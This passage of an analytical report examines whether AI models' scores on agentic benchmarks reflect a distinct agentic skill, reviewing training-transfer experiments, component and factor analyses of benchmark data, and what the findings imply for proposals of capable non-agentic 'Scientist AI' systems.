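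These gains are compatible with all three predictions, because every test involved coding and none measured knowledge. But they show how a modest change in working habits can greatly change scores. The original model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. A model that checks its work a little more carefully can turn many such near misses into successes.

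DeepSeek's controlled experiment with V3.2 is a better test of transfer between fields. Training on synthetic general tasks alone raised the model's scores on three tool-use benchmarks. The synthetic tasks came from 1,827 artificial environments, whereas one of the benchmarks, MCP-Universe, connects the model to real services for maps, finance and web search. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the model hadn't encountered any of the benchmarks' tools or environments during reinforcement learning. But it had probably been trained on similar tasks before, because the starting model had learned from a specialist model for general tool use.

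*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) also reports substantial gains on tau2-Bench and the multi-turn part of BFCL for models with 8 and 14 billion parameters trained on synthetic tasks in simulated environments.

The evidence on whether coding practice helps with other agentic work is contradictory. DeepSeek found that training only on coding and search didn't help on the same three benchmarks, which supports the first prediction, although the comparison was not well controlled. But the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that the company's model improved at other agentic tasks, mathematics and general reasoning after training in about 120,000 coding environments. That training was very large and included command-line jobs as well as bug fixing, so a smaller or narrower program might not have had the same effect.

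### From mathematics to tool use

Training in reasoning does much less for tool use, even if the model uses a tool while it reasons. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that learned to solve mathematics problems by running code. Its reasoning improved in other subjects, including the science questions of GPQA Diamond, but it did no better at following instructions or on BFCL. Knowing how to use one calculating tool evidently doesn't make a model good at choosing among many unfamiliar ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) also found that skill with a code interpreter, learned only on mathematics, carried over to other kinds of reasoning problems.

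Other experiments have had similar results. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, reinforcement learning on ToolStar, an existing dataset that includes mathematics and search problems, didn't significantly improve agentic performance. *M2A* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which training on several kinds of reasoning didn't reliably help agents, and in which reasoning and tool use sometimes interfered with each other when trained together. DeepSeek R1's reasoning training also didn't improve its bug fixing.

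Even programming practice may not help if the model never has to explore anything. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that training on writing short, self-contained programs didn't transfer well to fixing bugs in whole code repositories. Training on writing documentation for a repository helped more, although the task is easier. Training on trajectories with more steps also helped more than training on the same number of short ones.

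Heavy mathematical training can also suppress tool use. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model for writing computer-checked proofs, was trained to imitate 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics and then trained with reinforcement learning in the same field, after which it had largely lost its ability to use tools. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that training it on 100 trajectories of tool use in proof writing substantially improved its general tool calling on BFCL. So few examples, all from one subject, can hardly have taught the model to use tools from scratch, so most of the ability must still have been there. A model can therefore look like a poor agent because of its latest training, even though a little more training would fix the problem.

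### Reasoning and knowledge after agentic training

Agentic training seems to affect reasoning and knowledge differently. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) compared several agentic datasets by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on each. Most of the datasets raised the model's scores on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, which test school mathematics and science reasoning, but all of them lowered its scores on MMLU and CSQA, which depend more on knowledge.

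The losses can be large when a model learns by ordinary imitation. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), imitating examples of tool calls lowered a model's average on three general tests from 81.1 to 74.8. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), imitating agent data lowered a model's GPQA Diamond score from 51.5% to 44.6%. Reinforcement learning designed to teach critical reasoning, also using only agentic data, raised the score from 51.5% to 53.4%. That gain is only about four questions, so it may be noise, but the method clearly avoided the loss. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* found a similar difference after mathematical training. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred better to other tasks than models trained by imitation, which often became worse at tasks that don't require reasoning.

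Developers of large models can avoid much of this damage by continuing to train on general material. DeepSeek's mixed reinforcement learning, for example, is partly meant to keep the model from losing one skill while it learns another. So when an 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score falls after it is trained to imitate tool calls, that is poor evidence that Claude or Gemini lost knowledge in the same way.

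Xiaomi's result is the best evidence for the third prediction, but its model's scores are still uneven. In Xiaomi's own comparison, MiMo-V2-Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking are almost level on GPQA Diamond (84.3% and 84.5%) and MMLU-Pro (84.9% and 84.6%). MiMo leads by 10.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and by 6 on tau2-Bench, although the two are level on Terminal-Bench Hard. Coding practice may have improved every ability, but apparently not equally, and a residual disappears only if general scores keep pace with agentic ones.

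### How unfamiliar are the test tasks?

Some of the measured transfer probably comes from overlap between the training and the tests. The office training tasks reused some tool servers and tool descriptions from Tool-Decathlon's code, and Tool-Decathlon showed the largest gain of the outside benchmarks. Without it, the average gain falls from 5.4 to 4.4 points. The customer-support training also has much in common with the retail part of tau2-Bench, although the shops and databases are different.

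Tests can also become more familiar when researchers adapt them. *Agent World Model* (2026) trained agents in 526 synthetic environments, then converted three benchmarks, including tau2-Bench and MCP-Universe, to a uniform interface with one tool for listing the available functions and another for calling them. This makes the results easier to compare, but it removes one of the difficulties of working with unfamiliar software.

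Practice with particular actions also matters. When *Hybrid-Gym* removed the file-editing steps from some of its training trajectories, the model solved far fewer SWE-bench tasks. Some of a model's apparent general skill at working in repositories may therefore come from practice with a particular editing command.

However, familiarity with the format can't easily explain all the transfer. The office-trained model gained about 5 points on the agentic and multi-turn parts of BFCL but got slightly worse on part of the benchmark's simpler material. If it had only learned how to format a tool call, its scores on the simple questions should have improved too. It's also hard to see how the format of spreadsheet tasks could explain the gain on SWE-bench Pro.

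Surface similarity between tasks was also a poor predictor of transfer in the study by Liu and colleagues. Training on Sokoban's box puzzles improved performance in the simulated laboratory more than training on ALFWorld's household tasks did, even though the household tasks look much more like the laboratory ones. The environments that transferred best gave the model a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. That pattern could be a coincidence because there were only four environments, so Liu and colleagues tested part of it directly. When they added irrelevant details to what the model saw during training, its performance in other environments improved.

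Earlier training of a model like Qwen3.5 or Kimi K2.7 Code may have included agentic material, so a benchmark absent from its latest training may still resemble something in its earlier training data. The latest training may then be reviving an existing skill, as it did in Goedel-Prover-V2.

### Which prediction fits best?

The results tentatively support the second prediction, a shared agentic skill. Narrow practice doesn't explain why training on office work improved software engineering, and a general improvement doesn't explain why knowledge scores stay level or fall. Still, most of the gain stays with the kind of task the model practiced. The third prediction may be partly right about reasoning, so residuals should shrink more when the general scores come from reasoning tests than from knowledge tests.

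The case for the second prediction would be stronger if one experiment had measured both transfer and knowledge in a large model. Knowledge loss shows most clearly in small models trained by imitation. A single training run of a larger model produced the clearest transfer between distant agentic tasks, but that model's knowledge was not tested separately afterwards.

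## Do the departures show a separate agentic skill?

The departures show that benchmark scores reflect more than general capability and noise, but the case for one separate agentic skill is weak. Claude models score higher than predicted on several kinds of agentic work. Models from other developers often score higher than predicted on one kind and lower on another. Statistical searches for an agentic dimension have produced different results depending on which models and benchmarks they included.

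### What the size of a departure can show

Suppose an agentic benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with general capability across a wide range of models. General capability then explains 64% of the variance in its scores (0.8 squared) and leaves 36% unexplained. If 10% of the variance is measurement noise, a separate agentic skill can account for at most 26%. That 26% also includes any effects specific to the benchmark, such as its harness or how many of its answers the models have memorized.

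Short tests have more noise. On a 66-task test like Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, noise makes up about 17% of the variance, and the most that agentic skill could explain falls to 19%.

The unexplained share also varies widely between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports that individual benchmarks correlate with the ECI at between 0.46 and 0.96, so the ECI leaves 79% of the variance unexplained for the least correlated benchmark and 8% for the most correlated.

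A second agentic benchmark helps identify what the unexplained 26% consists of. If two benchmarks each correlate 0.8 with general capability and have nothing else in common, they should correlate 0.64 with each other. If the whole 26% is a skill they share, the correlation should be 0.90. A correlation of 0.77 would mean that half of the 26% is shared and half is specific to each benchmark.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a similar rule that psychologists use to decide whether an ability is separate from others. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with tests of other abilities. If a mathematics benchmark correlates as well with a geography quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, the scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

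These percentages, like the correlations behind them, depend on how much the models vary in ability. If general capability varied half as much in the first example, the part specific to the benchmark or to agentic work would make up half of the total instead of a quarter.

### Do the same models depart in the same direction?

A separate agentic skill would produce residuals that are consistent across agentic benchmarks and over time, in models from more than one developer. Claude models come closest to meeting the first two conditions. Most generations have a software-engineering ECI above their general ECI, and Claude models also did better than predicted on METR's tasks and in the simulated bank. But results from one developer aren't enough to distinguish a general skill from an effect of how Anthropic builds its models.

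The bank provides some evidence from other developers' models. Guo and colleagues calculated a gap for each of seven operations, such as planning and choosing actions. Six of their 15 models were on the same side of the prediction for all seven. Three Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max were always above it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were always below. If the gaps were independent, only about one model in 64 would do this by chance. They aren't, since one bad decision can lower several scores, but models from four developers do seem to score consistently above or below their predictions in the bank.

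This consistency often disappears between kinds of work. GLM-5.2 beat its prediction in the bank by 5 points, but on CAISI's coding and cybersecurity tests it did worse relative to Claude Opus 4.8 than its science scores suggested. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell 14 points short in the bank and did badly on MirrorCode, but it had the highest estimated ability in two analyses that separated models from their harnesses. Kimi K3.1 Pro led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but was far behind Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science. A shared skill could still exist, but it can't be the main cause of these models' residuals.

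Qin and colleagues were more optimistic in 2025. They suggested that the few models that did well on all types of agent benchmark may have a universal "agentic ability". Their examples are weak evidence for this. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were in the top group on SWE-bench Verified, and LongCat-Flash and GLM-4.5 had the highest scores on Terminal-Bench, so only GLM-4.5 led on both.

Song and colleagues argue against a separate skill because fixing a bug in a repository requires planning, writing code and checking it, all of which cheaper non-agentic tests already measure. On this view, agentic skill is a mixture of ordinary abilities, and a residual arises when a general index weights those abilities differently from the agentic task. Their successful predictions from short questions fit this view, but would also fit a separate skill if agentic training affects how a model answers short questions.

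Agents' behavior also varies along more than one dimension. The two action traits that Zhao and colleagues identified, planning and analysis, are separate factors that explain 43% and 35% of the variance in what agents did.

### The component that turned out to be Claude

Principal component analysis finds the main dimensions on which models differ, starting with the one on which they differ most. A model's position on each dimension is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the spread between models.

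Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method in 2025 to benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it looks like general capability. Epoch then compared each component's size with those from random data of the same shape. The second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

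These are the second component's main weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a falling ball will land | −0.28 |
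| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

The post's author first interpreted this as strength in agentic tasks and weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. Agentic skill would explain this ranking, but so would any other trait that Claude models share and OpenAI models lack.

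A model can also score high on this component without being good at agentic work. A model that is one standard deviation above average on each of the four agentic tests and average on everything else scores 0.42 + 0.37 + 0.35 + 0.33 = 1.47 on the component. A model that is average on the agentic tests but one standard deviation below average on the two visual tests and FrontierMath scores 0.89, which is 60% as high.

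The "Claudiness" component is also an odd match for Claude's reputation, which is for software engineering. The component's agentic side consists of computer use, office work and a video game. SWE-bench Verified is not listed among the main weights, so its weight, positive or negative, can be no larger than about 0.26. In the first component, SWE-bench Verified has a weight of 0.23 and GSO has a weight of 0.22, so both behave largely like tests of general capability.

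Missing scores may have exaggerated the pattern. Epoch filled each gap in the table with an average of the five most similar models' scores, weighted by similarity. Models from the same developer tend to resemble each other, so a few good Claude results in computer use could have raised the estimates for Claude models that hadn't been tested on it. Epoch acknowledges that the component isn't very statistically significant, but finds it believable because it matches what people take to be Anthropic's priorities.

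### A larger table with a different result

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, repeated the exercise with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They hid some of the known scores, predicted them using different numbers of dimensions, and got the smallest errors with two. The first dimension was again general capability, with positive weights on all 133 benchmarks.

Claude models also ranked high on the second dimension here, taking four of the top five places, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took the fifth. But the benchmarks at each end of the dimension were different.

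| Analysis | Benchmarks at the end with most Claude models | Benchmarks at the opposite end |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer use, office work, Factorio | Video and visual prediction, very hard mathematics |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Long documents, coding | Agentic web search, cybersecurity, competition mathematics |

Both analyses put Claude at the opposite end of the second dimension from difficult mathematics. They disagree about where agentic work falls. Neither puts agentic search on Claude's side, and only one puts it on the opposite side. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the second dimension is agentic skill.

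The age of the benchmarks may explain part of the result. Two of the five benchmarks at the far end are mathematics contests from 2026, whereas the Claude models at the other end date from 2024 and 2025. Only 23% of the table contains real scores, so the method had to estimate many results for older models on newer tests.

Scores on five non-agentic tests (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) were enough to recover models' public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That figure understates the error, because the researchers chose the five tests using the same table of scores and counted them as having no error. A stricter test on 27 models, using only models released earlier and five randomly chosen scores, had a median error of 4.83 points. Most departures from a two-number description of a model are therefore small, although the second number partly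 absorbs a developer's typical profile.

Knowing which developer made a model may improve predictions further. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos had GPT-5.5 predict a missing score from five similar models, its median error was 4.7 points with the names hidden and 3.5 with the names visible. GPT-5.5 may have used information about what each developer's models are usually good at, or it may have memorized some of the scores.

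Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found a related effect among more than 4,000 open models. Information about who contributed a model explained about 9% of the variance relevant to its ranking, more than its architecture did. That category also covers differences in documentation and where a model came from, so it doesn't measure developers' training methods alone. Still, the result suggests that Claude is not the only model family with a profile of its own.

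Grouping benchmarks instead of models also gives mixed results. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* grouped 27 of Epoch's measures by how similarly models scored on them. Three different methods put SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, APEX-Agents and GDPval, a test of economically useful work, in the same group, as we would expect if they drew on a shared agentic skill. But that group also included chess puzzles, while METR's time horizon and GSO were in another group with FrontierMath and ARC-AGI.

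The post suggests that chess belongs there because it also requires thinking several steps ahead. That doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 30 points on chess puzzles and lost to it by 24 on MirrorCode. The groups are also based on scores that weren't adjusted for general capability, and many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common.

### Is general capability one ability or many?

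Whether agentic skill is separate depends partly on what general capability is. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that each require their own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers work on all the abilities at once.

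The deep and contingent worlds would both produce a large first component. In the deep world, residuals should be little more than noise, however the developer trains the model. In the contingent world, when a developer concentrates on one field, the residual grows in that field and other scores don't change. Epoch regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

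Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data to be stronger evidence. This is not decisive, because the data might also improve performance on many other tasks. Testing models on an unusual new benchmark would help, but outsiders can't tell what would be unusual for a model because they don't know what is in its training data.

Training experiments rule out the pure forms of both the deep world and the contingent world. DeepSeek substantially raised V4 Flash's agentic scores while its science score hardly moved. In a purely deep world, the science score should have risen too. Surge AI's office-work training also improved software engineering, which shouldn't happen in a purely contingent world.

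Psychologists have long debated the same question about human intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes a middle position, first proposed in 1916, that test scores correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of simpler processes. In language models, this would explain why training on one task partly carries over to others. For example, checking one's work helps with both spreadsheets and code but does little for a chemistry question. "Agentic skill" would then be a convenient name for a group of habits that many agentic tasks need.

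### A model with an agentic axis

The strongest statistical case for a separate agentic dimension is a September 2026 extension of the ECI that gives each model four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has four weights, a difficulty and a floor, which is the score that guessing would produce:

expected score = floor + (1 − floor) / (1 + exp(−(weighted sum of the four abilities − difficulty)))

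Because the formula adds the abilities together, an AI model's strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The analysis did not use labels showing which benchmarks were agentic, but one of its four axes depended mostly on GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-bench Pro, which all involve long tasks. The other three were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, and older question-answering tests.

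The data alone did not determine these axes. Only 6% of the table had scores, so the average test-taker had about six results to estimate four abilities from. Repeated runs produced two different sets of axes until the researchers added two assumptions. They ranked the human groups, with experts at least as good as generalists at everything, and they assumed, more weakly, that each new model in a family improves on the one before.

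| Version | Different sets of axes found | How much worse it predicted left-out scores than the final version |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1 | 1,000 |
| Three axes, both assumptions | 2 | 191 |
| Four axes, no added assumptions | 2 | 107 |
| Four axes, human ordering only | 2 | 109 |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 1 | 0 |

The last column is in units of log probability, summed over the scores. The final version predicted far better than a version with one axis, but three axes were enough to get about four fifths of that improvement.

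A second axis improves the predictions partly because the data include people. Average humans score almost 100% on VPCT, and highly skilled people outside their own field score 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing. Many language models do poorly on VPCT and well on GPQA Diamond. No single scale can fit both people and these models, so a second axis would improve the predictions even if all language models differed only in general capability.

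The agentic axis is also the least stable of the four. In four of the ten final runs, the human groups were much lower on it than in the other six, and 18 older or smaller models changed position. The leading models hardly moved, so the instability affects comparisons with people more than comparisons among current models.

The question-answering axis also partly reflects when models came out, because the benchmarks that best define it have results only for models from mid-2024 or earlier. The agentic axis may have the reverse problem, because its defining benchmarks are recent and most of their results are for recent models.

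Even a reliable agentic axis would not by itself explain the departures. The four-axis model has no separate general factor, so an AI model that improves at everything rises on all four axes. A residual depends on whether an AI model is higher on the agentic axis than its position on the other three would suggest.

### Can factor analysis reveal abilities at all?

Some researchers doubt that this kind of analysis can identify what models are able to do. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival evaluation method, argues that factor analysis needs a stable population and a wide range of tests. Human abilities change slowly enough to meet the first condition, but language models change every few months. Psychologists also spent decades assembling suitable tests for humans.

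Changes in the population of models make a separate agentic skill especially hard to identify. Factor analysis detects only differences between models, so it misses any ability that all models in a generation have or all lack. There was no agentic factor to find when hardly any model could complete agentic tasks. Such a factor could appear when some developers start training for these tasks and disappear when the others catch up, even though every model has improved at them.

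*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* shows that results can depend heavily on the period studied. On the same four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. This could mean that models have become more specialized, but the later group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend.

The ADeLe Team also objects that Epoch's component analysis relied mostly on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. It adds that such studies disagree about the number of factors, and that the one to three factors they find can't explain how unevenly models perform. The last point is not entirely convincing, because quirks and noise in individual benchmarks can produce a good deal of unevenness even if no further abilities are involved.

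*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* objects that the factors researchers extract are often proxies for model size. In an early study of 29 models, one factor correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Developers also tend to release only models that did well in their own tests, so the available models aren't a fair sample.

The thesis keeps factor analysis and proposes a remedy. In its statistical model, an AI model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with some measurement error. This approach predicted scores on left-out tests better than a rival method based on scaling laws. It would be difficult to apply to Claude, GPT or Gemini because their developers don't publish the models' sizes.

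Hardy and colleagues show that a more complicated structure can fit the data better but predict worse. They compared six structures on the open models. The most flexible one fit best by a conventional measure but was among the worst at predicting held-out answers. A structure with one general factor and an independent factor for each benchmark predicted best. Their benchmarks weren't agentic, but the result is a reason not to accept an agentic factor just because adding it improves the fit.

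ADeLe avoids factor analysis by defining 18 abilities in advance and rating how much of each a question requires. Its developers used these ratings to predict how 15 models would do on questions from unfamiliar tasks. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the predicted chance of success was higher for the first about 80% of the time. None of the models was newer than OpenAI's o1 generation, so this doesn't show how well the method works for current agents.

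"Volume", which rates how long a task would take a person, is probably the closest of ADeLe's 18 scales to agentic work. ADeLe's developers found it very useful for prediction. Part of what looks like agentic skill may therefore be the ability to keep going on long tasks, whether or not they involve tools.

### Highly capable systems that are not agents

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and answer questions without acting in it to pursue goals. Experience with existing models gives little reason to count on developers being able to make such a system extremely capable but very bad at agentic work. That might be possible if agentic skill were fully separate from general capability.

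No leading model has been hopeless at agentic work in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro had some of the highest knowledge scores among the 15 models that Guo and colleagues tested. In the bank test, it scored only 40 out of 100 for choosing the right action, compared with 54 to 60 for the Claude models, but it did very well on other agentic tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's time horizon was just over a third of what was predicted, but it could still complete about half of the tasks that take people 39 minutes. Even DeepSeek R1, whose later training emphasized reasoning, fixed about 45% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

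The most extreme weakness on a single test was DeepSeek V4 Flash's 7% on DeepSWE, which retraining raised to 54% within a few months. Such retraining sometimes needs very little data, as when 100 trajectories restored much of a mathematical model's ability to use tools. Larger improvements can take a lot of computing power, but usually far less than training a new model from scratch.

Weakness at agentic work is a poor safeguard under both the deep and contingent explanations. If the deep explanation is right, greater capability would bring agentic skill. If the contingent explanation is right, a system could remain a weak agent until somebody trained it, and anyone with access to its parameters could do so. Someone without that access could build a harness that repeatedly asks the system which command is most likely to fix a bug, runs that command and reports the result. The system and harness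 together would be an agent, even though the system would only be answering questions.

Bengio and colleagues, however, propose a system that has no goals of its own but may still be skilled, and agentic benchmarks don't measure whether a model has goals. A model can be pursuing a goal and fail a task because it misunderstands a tool, while one that could plan a long project may have no aim beyond answering the question. The departures are therefore evidence about how easily people could turn a capable question-answering system into an agent, but little evidence about whether developers can build such a system without goals.
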